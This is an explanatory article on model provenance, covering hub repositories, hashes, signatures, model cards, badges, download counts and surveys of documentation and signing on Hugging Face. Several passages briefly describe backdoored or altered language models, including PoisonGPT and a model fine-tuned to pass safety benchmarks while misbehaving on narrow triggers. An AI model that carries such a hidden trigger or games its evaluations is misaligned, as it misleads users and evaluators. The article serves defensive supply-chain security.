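# Model provenance: why model cards and repositories do not guarantee where published model weights come from

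## What provenance means for published model weights

Model provenance is the verifiable history of who published a trained machine-learning model, what went into it, and what steps produced it. Provenance matters most for models whose developers publish the weights, because anyone can copy such a model, alter it and publish the result. Sites such as Hugging Face host both original releases and altered copies, and users often have little besides the uploader's description to show where a model came from.

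### Weights, hubs and copies

A neural network's weights are the numbers it uses to compute output from input. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good. After training, they hold nearly everything that distinguishes one language model from another of the same design. Seven billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 14 gigabytes. The developer publishes the weights with some smaller files: a configuration that gives the network's shape, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the network processes, and sometimes program code.

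A hub is a website that hosts model files for the public. Each model has its own repository, a folder whose earlier versions the hub keeps. The repository's address has the form Author/ModelName, where "Author" is the namespace, the name of the account that controls the repository. Whoever controls that account can replace the files and also writes the model card, the description shown on the model's page.

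Few developers download model weights by hand. They write the repository's address into a program, and a software library fetches the files from the hub and loads them into memory. The library fetches the newest version unless the developer specifies a fixed one, which is called pinning. Without pinning, the program loads whatever the account holder has put at that address by the time it runs. The library does not ordinarily check who the account holder is.

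Published weights rarely stay in one repository. Someone fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data, and uploads the result under their own account. Others publish only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users attach to the original model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to make one. Some people merge models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. Because few people own hardware that can run a large model at full precision, third parties also publish quantized files, which are copies that store each weight at lower precision. At four bits per weight, the 14-gigabyte model shrinks to about 3.5 gigabytes. If two third parties each convert ten fine-tuned versions of one model to five precisions, they produce a hundred sets of files, none made by the original developer. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks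 of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes the systems that companies build on such models as depending on interconnected chains of pretrained models, third-party libraries, datasets and infrastructure.

### Five questions in one word

People who ask about a model's provenance may want any of several things, and evidence that settles one of them is often useless for another. Take an imaginary developer, Northlab, with a model at the address Northlab/Base. Someone who has just downloaded a copy might ask:

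- Are these, byte for byte, the files that the publisher released? (integrity)
- Did Northlab release them, or somebody using its name? (publisher authenticity)
- Which earlier models and data does the model derive from? (lineage)
- If this is a quantized or otherwise converted copy, is it the honest result of converting the model it names? (faithfulness)
- Is the model safe to use?

Suppose the user has landed on N0rthlab/Base, an impostor's page with a zero in place of the letter o. The page lists a hash for every file, and the downloaded files match those hashes. The download therefore passes the integrity check, even though the files came from the impostor.

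Even if the account is genuine, Northlab may claim to have trained the model from scratch when it fine-tuned a competitor's. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct a model's lineage afterwards with confidence, so much depends on what the maker recorded at the time. Google Cloud therefore advises developers to capture a model's metadata while they create it, in a form that shows any later tampering.

A copy can descend from the model it names and still be misleading. For example, a third party could download Northlab/Base, train it a little so that it favours one company's products, quantize the result and publish it as "Northlab Base, 4-bit". The file does descend from Northlab's model, but the name implies that the model was only quantized and hides the extra training.

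Even without tampering, a converted model is no better than its source. If poisoned training data left a backdoor in the original (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input), the quantized copy may well have it too. A release from a genuine publisher can also be unsafe, as happened with XZ Utils, a file compression library used in Linux systems around the world. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar et al., 2025), a report on a meeting of software-security practitioners, recounts how a malicious contributor slowly became a trusted maintainer of the project and then used that position to build in a backdoor. Another developer discovered it by accident in March 2024, before the compromised versions had spread widely. Those versions would have passed a check that they came from an authorised maintainer.

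A user who cannot establish where model weights came from still doesn't know whether anyone tampered with them, since a stranger's re-upload may be a perfect copy of a good model.

### Hashes and signatures

A file hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one word or 14 gigabytes. The same file always gives the same value, changing any byte gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given file's hash. So a user who has the released file's hash from a trusted source can hash the download and compare the two. But an attacker who can replace a file on a page can often replace the hash printed beside it. The same weights can also behave differently with another tokenizer or configuration, and Rahman and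 colleagues report a discussion in which practitioners left open which of a model's files a hash needs to cover.

A signer uses a secret private key and the hash of the files to compute a digital signature, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. The check still succeeds if somebody copies the files and signature to another account. The person checking must also know whose key it is, because a lookalike account such as N0rthlab can sign its files too.

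Google (2025) makes the case for signing models by analogy with code signing, an established practice for software. It wants developers to sign models during training and users to verify them whenever they are uploaded to a hub, selected for an application, or used as an input to another training run. Google argues that if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, each user can then trust the model. That is reasonable for integrity and authenticity but too strong for safety, since a developer with secure machines can still train on poisoned data. A developer can also sign a false statement. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a paper from an industry group, allows for this by letting consumers decide whom to trust. They can reduce their trust in an author's identity if one of the author's claims turns out to be false, but only after someone discovers that it is.

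### Why weights are hard to inspect

A user who doubts the publisher of open-source software can read the code or pay someone to read it. This is far from foolproof, and one participant in the meeting that Rahman and colleagues describe compared detecting malicious code changes to the halting problem, which computer scientists have proved no general procedure can solve. But source code at least consists of statements that a reader can understand. A weights file consists of billions of numbers, hardly any of which means anything alone. Comparing two versions does not reveal which part is suspicious either, because fine-tuning can shift nearly all the numbers by small amounts. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, maintains a list of the ten leading risks to language-model applications. Its entry *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* calls models "binary black boxes" and warns that static inspection,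 which means examining the file without running it, offers little assurance.

Running a model reveals only the faults that the tester happens to trigger. A backdoor might respond to just one sequence of five tokens (the units that the tokenizer produces) from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, such sequences, and the model may behave normally on all the others. Published benchmarks are an even weaker check, because an attacker can prepare for them. OWASP describes a scenario in which an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove key safety features, while ensuring that it scores highly on safety benchmarks and misbehaves only on narrow triggers.

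Software companies can also refuse files that they cannot trace to source code. Some companies at the practitioners' meeting have banned binary artifacts internally, so that everything they run comes from a trusted build environment. This rule is hard to apply to a downloaded language model. Rebuilding one would require repeating the expensive training, and many developers who publish weights publish neither the data nor the full training recipe.

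A bad repository can do harm through code that runs when the model loads, or through altered weights that change the model's output. The two require different defences.

Malicious code is the more familiar danger. Older PyTorch weights files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file, so loading a model can install malware or steal passwords. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights as plain data. *OWASP's cure for a sick AI supply chain*, a guide to OWASP's advice from the security trade publication SC Media, calls Safetensors the preferred format for this reason. Scanners can also search a repository for suspicious code, since there is something definite to look for.

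Malware scanners don't detect altered weights because the alteration adds no malicious code. The file loads normally in either format, and the damage appears only in the model's output, perhaps months later and to someone who has never heard of the repository. In PoisonGPT, a well-known demonstration on Hugging Face, the makers directly changed a model's parameters so that it spread misinformation. SC Media notes that a model manipulated in this way can still pass tests. The alteration can also be in a separate file. Popular serving software lets an operator apply a downloaded adapter to a model already in use, and OWASP warns that a malicious adapter can compromise an otherwise sound base model. The safetensors format protects against malicious code, but not against altered weights.

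### How practitioners describe the gap

If users can't judge weights by looking at them, they have to rely on knowing where the weights came from, but the 2025 OWASP entry states that "Currently there are no strong provenance assurances in published models." According to the entry, users rely on model cards and their documentation, which don't guarantee a model's origin. It adds that an attacker can compromise a supplier's account on a repository site or create a similar one, and combine either with social engineering (tricking people into trusting the result). An attentive user may notice an imitation because its address differs from the real one, but checking the address won't reveal a compromised account, since the page is the supplier's real page.

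OWASP recommends using models only from verifiable sources, and checking them with signatures and file hashes "to compensate for the lack of strong model provenance". These checks help verify integrity and publisher authenticity, but do little to establish lineage, faithfulness or safety. The entry is guidance from security specialists and includes no figures on how many models lack a signature or how often either route has succeeded.

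OWASP has since issued a new edition of the list, dated August 3 (OWASP, 2026). Supply-chain risk drops from third place to fourth because excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The drop is therefore little evidence of a change in supply-chain risk itself. Provenance appears to remain within the entry's scope. Invicti, a security vendor, lists "artifact-trust failure" as part of it, and Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another vendor's summary, gives model provenance checks as a mitigation. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, mentions tampering and malicious replacement among the attacks on models and adapters. None of these accounts reports whether the new edition keeps the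 2025 statement about missing assurances.

Industry practitioners had raised the same difficulty earlier, at a September 2024 meeting reported by Rahman and colleagues. Three academic researchers brought together 12 practitioners from nine companies under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. One participant called it an open problem to verify that models downloaded from repositories come from their claimed authors and that nobody has tampered with them. A single remark is thin evidence of how companies in general fare, and it predates Google's 2025 case for signing. Still, everyone present agreed that securing the supply chain of language models should be a priority. They left open the question of how anyone can know that a version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, found on Hugging Face is actually Llama.

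## What model cards and repository pages can and cannot prove

Someone who wants to know whether a repository really holds Llama will probably start with its model card, but model cards were designed for a different purpose.

### What model cards are for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model. At the time, developers often released models with little information about how well they worked, or for whom. Face-recognition systems, for example, made more errors on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only after the systems were in use. A model card would therefore list the model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, and measured performance on different groups of people. One of the paper's two sample cards shows that when a smile detector labels someone as smiling, it is wrong much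 more often for older men than for other groups.

The card's first section names the person or organisation that developed the model, with a date and a version. The sample card for the smile detector credits researchers at Google and the University of Toronto. Mitchell and colleagues thought readers could use this information to spot conflicts of interest, but that only works if it is true. None of the nine sections they proposed contains a hash, a signature or anything else that ties the text to a particular file. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator(s)", doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits. But they were thinking of developers who misrepresent their own models, and did not discuss strangers posing as the developer.

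Hugging Face later built model cards into its site. Each card is a Markdown file, which is plain text with simple formatting marks, and it opens with metadata that programs can read, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The file sits in the same repository as the weights, so anyone who can replace the weights can also rewrite the card. Anyone who can read a card can copy it, so the impostor behind N0rthlab/Base can upload Northlab's card with its benchmark results, licence and the real developers' contact address. A later section describes an attack in which somebody did much the same with an OpenAI model's card.

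The metadata is no more trustworthy than the rest of the file. An uploader can declare a base model, the earlier model from which this one derives, by adding a line to the header. A developer who fine-tuned a competitor's model can leave the line out, and someone uploading a poisoned model can list "Llama" as its base.

### The 2026 complaint about missing lineage

In a position paper, a format for arguing a case, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, and 376 had fields about safety. They searched the cards for keywords in twelve categories of risk to find out what the cards covered. This is a crude measure, since some of the keywords are very general. For example, "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical,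 biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Those were the two most common categories, and a card that used the word only to promote the model would have counted towards both.

Most of their complaints are unrelated to origin: vague warnings with no tests behind them, the scarcity of acceptable-use policies (106 of the 500 models had one), and licences that conflict with such policies. Their complaint about "hidden heritage" does concern origin, specifically lineage. A model can owe much of its behaviour to another model without containing any of that model's weights. Its developer may have trained it on text the other model generated, trained it to imitate the other model's outputs (distillation), or used the other model to score its answers during training. If Northlab did any of these with a competitor's chatbot, Northlab/Base might refuse the same requests as the competitor's product,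 and a reader of the card would not know why.

According to Chae and colleagues, developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way. That's plausible, but they searched for keywords about safety topics, so their search doesn't measure how rare disclosure is. They propose a "safety card" with entries for the base model and its exact version, any merging, synthetic training data, distillation, feedback from other models, and the share of training data that came from upstream models. An honest developer who filled this in would tell users far more about lineage than most could find out for themselves.

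The developer would still fill it in, though. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting site. They do not list publisher authenticity among their complaints, and their template has no entry for a hash or signature of the weights, so an impostor could copy a completed safety card as easily as any other. They list cryptographic signing of cards as future work, but signing the card alone would not be enough. If Northlab signed its card, the impostor could copy both the card and its signature and put them beside different weights, and the signature would still be valid. The signed text would have to include hashes of the weights, and readers would need to know Northlab's key.

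### The other signals on the page

A model page also shows information that the uploader didn't write. The hub counts downloads, scans files for malware and records each commit, which is a saved change to the repository with an author's name and a date. Some of these signals are harder to fake than the card. The table covers two kinds of attacker, an imitator who opens a new account and a thief who gains the ability to publish from the genuine account.

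| Signal | Who asserts it | Who checks it | What it establishes | What an imitator needs | What an account thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | The account holder | The hub, through its login | Someone with access to the account uploaded the files | A similar name that is still free | Nothing more |
| Verified-organisation badge | The hub, at the organisation's request | The hub | The organisation passed the hub's identity check | A convincing application, perhaps with a look-alike domain | Nothing more |
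| Declared base model | The uploader | Nobody has to | What the uploader claims | One line of text | One line of text |
| Commit history | Whoever made each commit | The hub checks the right to upload, but not the author's name | A recorded order of changes | A copy of the original history | Nothing more |
| Signed-commit mark | The holder of the signing key | The hub, using a public key from an account's settings | A key registered on the hub signed the commit | A new key on the new account | The owner's private key, or access to the account's settings |
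| Displayed file hash | The hub | Anyone who hashes the download | The download matches the hub's copy | Nothing: the hub hashes any upload | Nothing: the hub hashes the new file |
| Download count | The hub | Nobody outside the hub | Programs requested certain files | A large number of requests | Nothing: the old count remains |
| Likes | Other account holders | The hub counts them | That many accounts clicked a button | Extra accounts, or deceived users | Nothing: the old likes remain |
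| Trending rank | The hub | Nobody outside the hub | Recent interest in the repository | A burst of activity | Nothing, if the model is already popular |
| Malware-scan result | The hub and its scanning partners | The scanning software | The scanners found nothing they recognise | A file with no detectable malicious code | A file with no detectable malicious code |

The ten signals are not independent of one another. An imitator has to reproduce each one separately, and a careful visitor may notice a missing badge or a low download count. But someone who takes over Northlab's account gets nearly all of them at once. If they replace the weights, the page keeps its name, badge, card, likes and download count, and the hub displays a correct hash of the malicious file.

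### Names and badges

Hugging Face's *Upload files to the Hub* says that people must log in before they upload, so the account name identifies the account that controls the repository, but not the people behind it. In *Organization Verification*, a forum thread started by abdusahmbzuai, someone who appears to work for Hugging Face explains that anyone can create an organisation under any name. Another user had complained that strangers had registered their organisation and were using its logos. The apparent employee took this to be about an account called jina-ai, and pointed out that it had no "Verified" badge. This person suggested asking the holder to transfer the name, writing to the legal department, or creating a new organisation such as "jinaai" and having that one verified, which would have left the more obvious name with a stranger.

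The badge is better evidence than the name because someone other than the account holder has checked the claim. In the thread, the employee describes the check as manual. Hugging Face's documentation page *Advanced Security* connects the badge to a verified domain name and lists the feature under the paid Team and Enterprise plans. GitHub, where many AI developers publish their software, similarly shows a "Verified" badge on an organisation's profile after the organisation verifies that it owns a web domain, according to GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*.

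Only Northlab should be able to verify northlab.com. But an impostor could buy a domain such as northlab-models.com and use it to apply for a badge, and might succeed unless a reviewer became suspicious. So the badge is most useful to visitors who know which domain it refers to.

The lack of a badge proves little. In *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, another forum thread, a user reports that their employer had two organisations on Hugging Face, and that one received the badge while the other was refused without notice. This is one person's account and the reason for the refusal is unclear, but a rule of downloading only from verified organisations would exclude some genuine publishers, along with everyone who publishes as an individual. The badge also applies to the organisation rather than its models, so a verified company can still misstate a model's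 lineage.

Hugging Face has made it harder to publish with stolen credentials. Organisations on the paid plans can require every member to use two-factor authentication. Since June 8, 2026, developers have also been able to publish from automated build systems without storing an access token there, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). An access token works like a password for programs, and a stored one can be stolen. The hub now checks the build system's own identity instead. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, calls this kind of publishing more secure than long-lived tokens but "not a panacea". An attacker who can alter the build could still publish through the approved route. The announcement also doesn't mention any mark that would show visitors which models were published this way.

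### Commits and signatures

Hugging Face stores repositories with git, a version-control system. Git hosts check who may upload a commit, but git lets the uploader enter any name as its author. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* suggests testing this by making a commit as Elon Musk, which GitHub will then link to Musk's profile. An impostor could likewise copy all of Northlab/Base to a new account, and the history there would show commits by Northlab's engineers going back to the original release.

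Signed commits are meant to fix this. The author creates a pair of keys with GPG, a standard signing program, then uploads the public key in the account settings and signs each commit with the private key. The hub marks a signed commit "Verified" if it can confirm the signature and "Unverified" if it can't. An unsigned commit gets no mark.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that a signed commit guarantees a file's origin, though not its safety. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the mark on a signed commit connects it to a key that someone has registered on the site. The impostor can register a key for N0rthlab and get the mark on every new commit. A thief with access to Northlab's settings could also add a key. The mark helps most against a thief who has stolen only an upload token, since that thief may be unable to add a key. The malicious commit would then lack the mark,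 and a visitor who knew that Northlab signs all its commits could notice.

Outsiders have had trouble checking these signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish the public keys needed to verify its users' signed commits. The researchers found few of the keys on public key servers, so they relied on the site's own verification marks. In a forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user had noticed that git's verification command could disagree with the website because the keys were not published. Someone apparently from Hugging Face replied that the company had discussed publishing them but had no date for doing so. Unless that has changed, visitors have to trust the site's verification result. A publisher can let them check its signatures independently by posting its public key on its own website.

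On some hosts, a change can be marked "Verified" without its author having a key. GitHub's *About web commit signing* describes a setting in the version of GitHub that companies run themselves. When it is on, the software signs changes on behalf of users who edit files in a browser. Such a signature shows that a logged-in user made the change, which adds little to what the account name already shows. Hugging Face's guide covers only keys that users upload.

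The "verified" mark can also appear on the page of an account that didn't write the commit. *Badge*, a small web application published on Hugging Face by aiqtech, is identified on its page as a duplicate of one from an account called openfree. The latest commit shown there is openfree's and is marked "verified", but the page doesn't indicate whose key signed it. There's no sign of anything improper, but a hurried visitor could easily think "verified" refers to aiqtech.

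### Popularity

A high download count is reassuring but much easier to produce than it seems. According to *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face counts requests for certain "query files", which by default include config.json, a small configuration file. Every request counts, including a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without fetching its contents. A program can therefore add a download without receiving any weights. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the download figures given to publishers do not combine repeated downloads by the same user. A program sending one request per second would make 86,400 requests in a day. Hugging Face may well filter out such obvious inflation, but the pages describing the count don't mention it.

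Ordinary software can also raise a model's download count. Software Mansion, a software company, documents a function called *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()*, which raises the count when an app fetches a file from one of the company's own repositories. This is a legitimate way to record real use, but it shows that client software can trigger a count deliberately. All-time totals can also fall, as users discuss in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. One user suggests that the hub may have corrected or filtered its data, but adds that nobody outside Hugging Face can tell.

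Likes and trending rank have similar weaknesses. Few people who like a model will have checked who uploaded the files, and an imitation can collect likes from the people it has fooled. Among popular models, more downloads don't predict more careful documentation either. Across the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied, differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords the cards contained. The comparison doesn't show whether obscure models have worse cards.

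### Malware scans and encrypted connections

*Malware Scanning* explains that Hugging Face runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, at each commit. If a file shows no result, its scan may be pending or may have failed. A second scan checks pickle files, which can run code when loaded. It lists the outside functions that the file would call and highlights suspicious ones, without running the file. Hugging Face warns that this method is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions on a best-effort basis.

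Hugging Face's documentation also states that ClamAV does not detect pickle exploits. That is probably out of date, because Cisco has since announced that ClamAV can find malicious code in common model files, including pickle files. Hugging Face has also added scanners from other companies. Its page on the scanner from the security firm JFrog, *Third-party scanner*, points out that other formats can also hide code.

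However good these scanners become, they examine a file's contents, which don't reveal who uploaded it. If Northlab and the impostor upload identical weights, the scanners will give both copies the same result. If the impostor then alters the weights, the copy will still pass. A scan can, however, detect malware that a thief puts into a genuine publisher's repository, which checking the account name would not do.

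The padlock in a browser's address bar means that the browser has an encrypted connection to the site named in the address, so nobody on the network between them can read or change the files on the way. The site's certificate belongs to Hugging Face, which serves both Northlab/Base and N0rthlab/Base, so the padlock doesn't help a reader tell the two repositories apart.

### When reputation is enough

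A visitor who finds an account with several years of releases, a verified badge and a large following still has good reason to think it belongs to the organisation it names. An imitator would need a long time to build such an account, and the real organisation might complain in the meantime. Hugging Face advises people to load files from users and organisations they trust, which is sensible as long as they have identified the right account.

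A link from the publisher's own website is the best way to do that. If northlab.com links to Northlab/Base, an imitator would also have to break into the website to send visitors elsewhere. Visitors should follow the link or copy the address exactly, because searching the hub for the name would show the look-alikes again. For a researcher who wants to compare a few models on an isolated computer, such a link from a reputable publisher is probably enough.

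Following the link once is not enough for a company whose program fetches the newest version every time it starts. An engineer who followed it in January can't tell from that who uploaded new files in June, perhaps with a stolen token. If the company pins one version, it only needs to know whether the owner controlled the account when that version was uploaded. The company could settle that too if Northlab had posted the files' hashes on its website, where a thief with access only to the hub account could not change them.

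Many users also want a quantized copy. If Northlab doesn't publish one, they have to choose among conversions by strangers, which Northlab has no reason to link to from its website. A converter may list Northlab/Base as the source, but that is the converter's own claim, and users have little besides the converter's reputation to judge whether the file is a faithful conversion.

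## Surveys of documentation and signing on model repositories

Someone who converts Northlab/Base can at least name it as the source on the new page, and other uploaders can state what their models derive from. Researchers have counted how many Hugging Face users do this and how many sign their uploads.

### How much uploaders declare

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face when they collected their data. They listed the models through the site's API, then requested each model's card separately. They found cards for 67.04% of the models, leaving roughly 600,000 without one.

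A model card may contain little information. Half of the cards had 238 words or fewer, and the shortest had 11 characters. As people fine-tune a model and others fine-tune the result, the cards also tend to get shorter and more of their text comes from templates or automatic generation, even though there is more history to document.

The broadest figures on lineage come from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026), a licence audit that collected the metadata of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models as of August 8, 2025. Of these, 29.6% had a declared base model and 7.1% (136,890 models) had declared training datasets. Both figures cover only machine-readable metadata fields, so they exclude training data named only in a card's prose.

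Some of the declared datasets were also hard to trace. The cards of the models that Jewitt and colleagues traced further contained 12,514 different dataset names, and the researchers matched 10,193 of them to a dataset on Hugging Face. They could not match the rest, nearly a fifth, often perhaps because the uploader had left out the account name that forms the first half of the address.

### What a blank field means

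The other 70.4% of uploaders may have left the base model field blank for different reasons, so a blank does not show that an uploader is hiding a base model. If Northlab trained its model from scratch, it has no base model to declare and is right to leave the field blank. A student who fine-tuned Llama may have forgotten to fill it in, and a company may have left it blank to pass off a competitor's model as its own.

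The count therefore doesn't give a rate of non-disclosure. If 30 of every 100 models declare a base model, the rate is about 14% if 35 of the 100 derive from another model, and about 67% if 90 do. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how many of the models with blank fields derive from another model, and that information is missing.

A blank training data section is more significant, because every trained model had training data. It can still be innocent, since someone who only quantizes a model does no training and may reasonably think the original model's page covers the data.

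Established publishers also leave documentation incomplete, so gaps do not single out suspicious ones. A user who rejected every model with incomplete documentation would reject most of the genuine ones. Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 models and datasets from 15 verified organisations with large followings, all labelled with common permissive licences. Only seven came with both the full licence text and a copyright notice, although these licences require people who pass the files on to preserve both. Among all 4,077 permissively labelled models in the audit, 4.8% had a notice that named a rights holder.

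Copyright notices matter for lineage because they're one of the few pieces of origin information that can travel with the files, but they usually get lost. Jewitt and colleagues followed 58 links from the few datasets with complete paperwork to models trained on them, and the dataset's notice survived in 16. They also followed 2,104 links from models with complete paperwork to applications, and the model's notice survived in 121, or 5.75%. Their software searched for the literal text, so it would have missed a reworded notice, but rewording is unlikely to explain losses on that scale.

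### What a filled field means

Laufer and colleagues used the declared base models to draw family trees. The tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 147 members across five generations, starting with IBM's original and its 18 direct descendants. It shows how far a model can spread, but it leaves out models that people fine-tuned from Granite without declaring it, and includes any that people falsely claimed were fine-tuned from it.

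A fair number of filled fields appear to be wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive down the trees. Models under Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, tend to sit upstream of models labelled Apache 2.0, which has far fewer conditions. Laufer and colleagues note that the new label sometimes departs from the parent model's terms. A person who fine-tunes a model cannot ordinarily cancel the original developer's conditions, so some of those labels are probably false, even if the uploader meant no harm.

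A model page can have every field filled in and still give a false history of the model. This is easy to overlook when software turns the fields into a score.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that went into an AI system. A company with such lists for all its products could search them for a model that turned out to contain a backdoor. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman tested how complete these lists are when software compiles them from existing model pages. They started with 2,942,466 models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran a free OWASP generator on each. The generator reads the model's card, metadata and configuration and writes a list in a standard format.

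The generator gives each list a score out of 100. It works out what share of the fields it could fill in each of five categories, multiplies each share by the category's weight, and adds up the results. It then deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing. The averages work out as follows:

| Category | Average share filled | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% | 20 | 20.0 |
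| General metadata | 40% | 20 | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 81.75% | 20 | 16.4 |
| Model-card information | 19.51% | 30 | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 68.02% | 10 | 6.8 |

That makes 57 points, and the deductions lower the average to 54.31. Every model gets the 20 points for required fields, however little its uploader wrote, because those fields are items such as the list's own format and serial number. All models scored between 46.6 and 68.7.

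The individual fields are more informative than the score. The generator found a licence for 73.14% of the models, a link to a source-code repository for 58.70%, training datasets for 39.35%, and a link to a research paper for 13.50%. The rate for datasets is more than five times that in the licence audit, probably in large part because Erfan and colleagues left out rarely downloaded models.

Some of the other results seem too low to describe the pages accurately. The generator found neither evaluation metrics nor a statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90%. It also counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a program that looks for a standard heading would miss many sections. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge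 that the way the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. Their low figures are best read as measuring what the generator could extract, which may be much less than uploaders wrote.

High figures can also mislead. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained anything beyond placeholder text. Nearly every list also named a supplier, but the generator presumably takes this from the account name and would therefore fill in the field for N0rthlab too.

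The top-scoring models are the strongest evidence against treating completeness as a sign of trustworthy origin. Of the 269 models tied at 68.7, many were redistributed or quantized versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, often in GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized models on ordinary computers. Someone who converts a model can copy the original's documentation and links to get a high score, and would get the same score if they had also retrained the model to favour one company's products.

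### How people trace lineage in practice

If a model's page doesn't settle where the model came from, a determined user can look elsewhere. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, July 2026) reports a survey of how people do this. The respondents were 50 "producers", who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 "consumers", who use Hugging Face models in software on GitHub. They were about 7% of the 697 producers and 5% of the 1,838 consumers invited by email. People with strong feelings about documentation may have been more likely to respond, and the percentages below come from small groups.

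Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The most common obstacles were much the same for both groups:

| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across sites and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented by its creators | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations | 36.0% | 24.2% |
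| No link from the derived model to its parent | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |

When people did check a base model, they most often used the repository's tags and model card (60.0% of producers and 40.0% of consumers). Many also consulted academic papers or relied on the organisation's reputation. Fewer audited the model by hand or inspected its weights (24.0% of producers and 14.7% of consumers). The most common check therefore relies on information on the model's own page, and wouldn't catch an uploader who had filled it in falsely.

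Lineage also seems to matter more to people who publish models than to people who use them. Among producers, 48.8% called disclosure of the base model critical when they choose a model, compared with a quarter of consumers. When asked for their three main worries about reusing models, 6.3% of consumers chose hidden upstream models, while 42.1% chose performance that doesn't match the claims. This is understandable, since users soon run into problems with a model that performs badly but may never have any because of an undisclosed base model.

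About two-thirds of the producers surveyed said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully. Only about a tenth said the same of proprietary details of the base model. This suggests that time pressure causes more of the gaps than secrecy does, though producers who conceal a model's parent are unlikely to admit it in a survey.

Ajibode and colleagues also claim that producers and consumers disagree about where information belongs. The two groups gave significantly different answers for 16 of 20 types of information. For example, 67.5% of producers record training settings in the README file, while 42.0% of consumers expect them in a configuration file. Some of the disagreement may only be about terminology, since producers most often put evaluation results in the "README" and consumers most often look for them in the "model card", which are normally the same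 file on Hugging Face.

When asked what would help, consumers favoured a mandatory model card template and a rule requiring publishers to disclose which other models their own depend on. Producers preferred naming rules, stricter version numbering and a visual map of lineage. Any of these might reduce the number of blank entries but would not necessarily reduce the number of false ones.

### Signing on four registries

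A signature is harder to fake than a filled-in field, but very few people on Hugging Face had used one when researchers last counted in detail. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* compares Hugging Face with three other registries (sites that distribute software packages): Maven Central for Java, PyPI for Python, and Docker Hub for container images, which bundle an application with everything it needs to run.

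The study's data run from the start of 2015 to the end of 2023. They predate the 2025 format for signing a model's files as a set, so the study's rates don't measure how many publishers have adopted that format.

The researchers kept only packages with at least five versions so they could follow changes over time. Hugging Face has no consistent version numbers, so they counted commits instead. They also removed models that require users to request access or accept terms, which left 128,338 of 559,517 models. The results therefore don't cover the many models that someone uploaded in one or two steps and never updated. For Maven Central, the researchers checked a random sample of 49,959 packages because downloading every file and signature would have taken too long.

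These are the rates for 2023. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Registry | Position on signing | Signed | Valid among signed | Signed and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% | About 71% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Discouraged from 2018, withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% | About 0.1% |
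| Hugging Face | None stated | About 0.06% | 23.9% | About 0.015% |

Of 2.02 million commits on Hugging Face, about 1,240 had signatures, and 296 of those signatures were valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 commits. Visitors in 2023 would hardly ever have seen the "Verified" mark, and they could have inferred nothing about a publisher from its absence.

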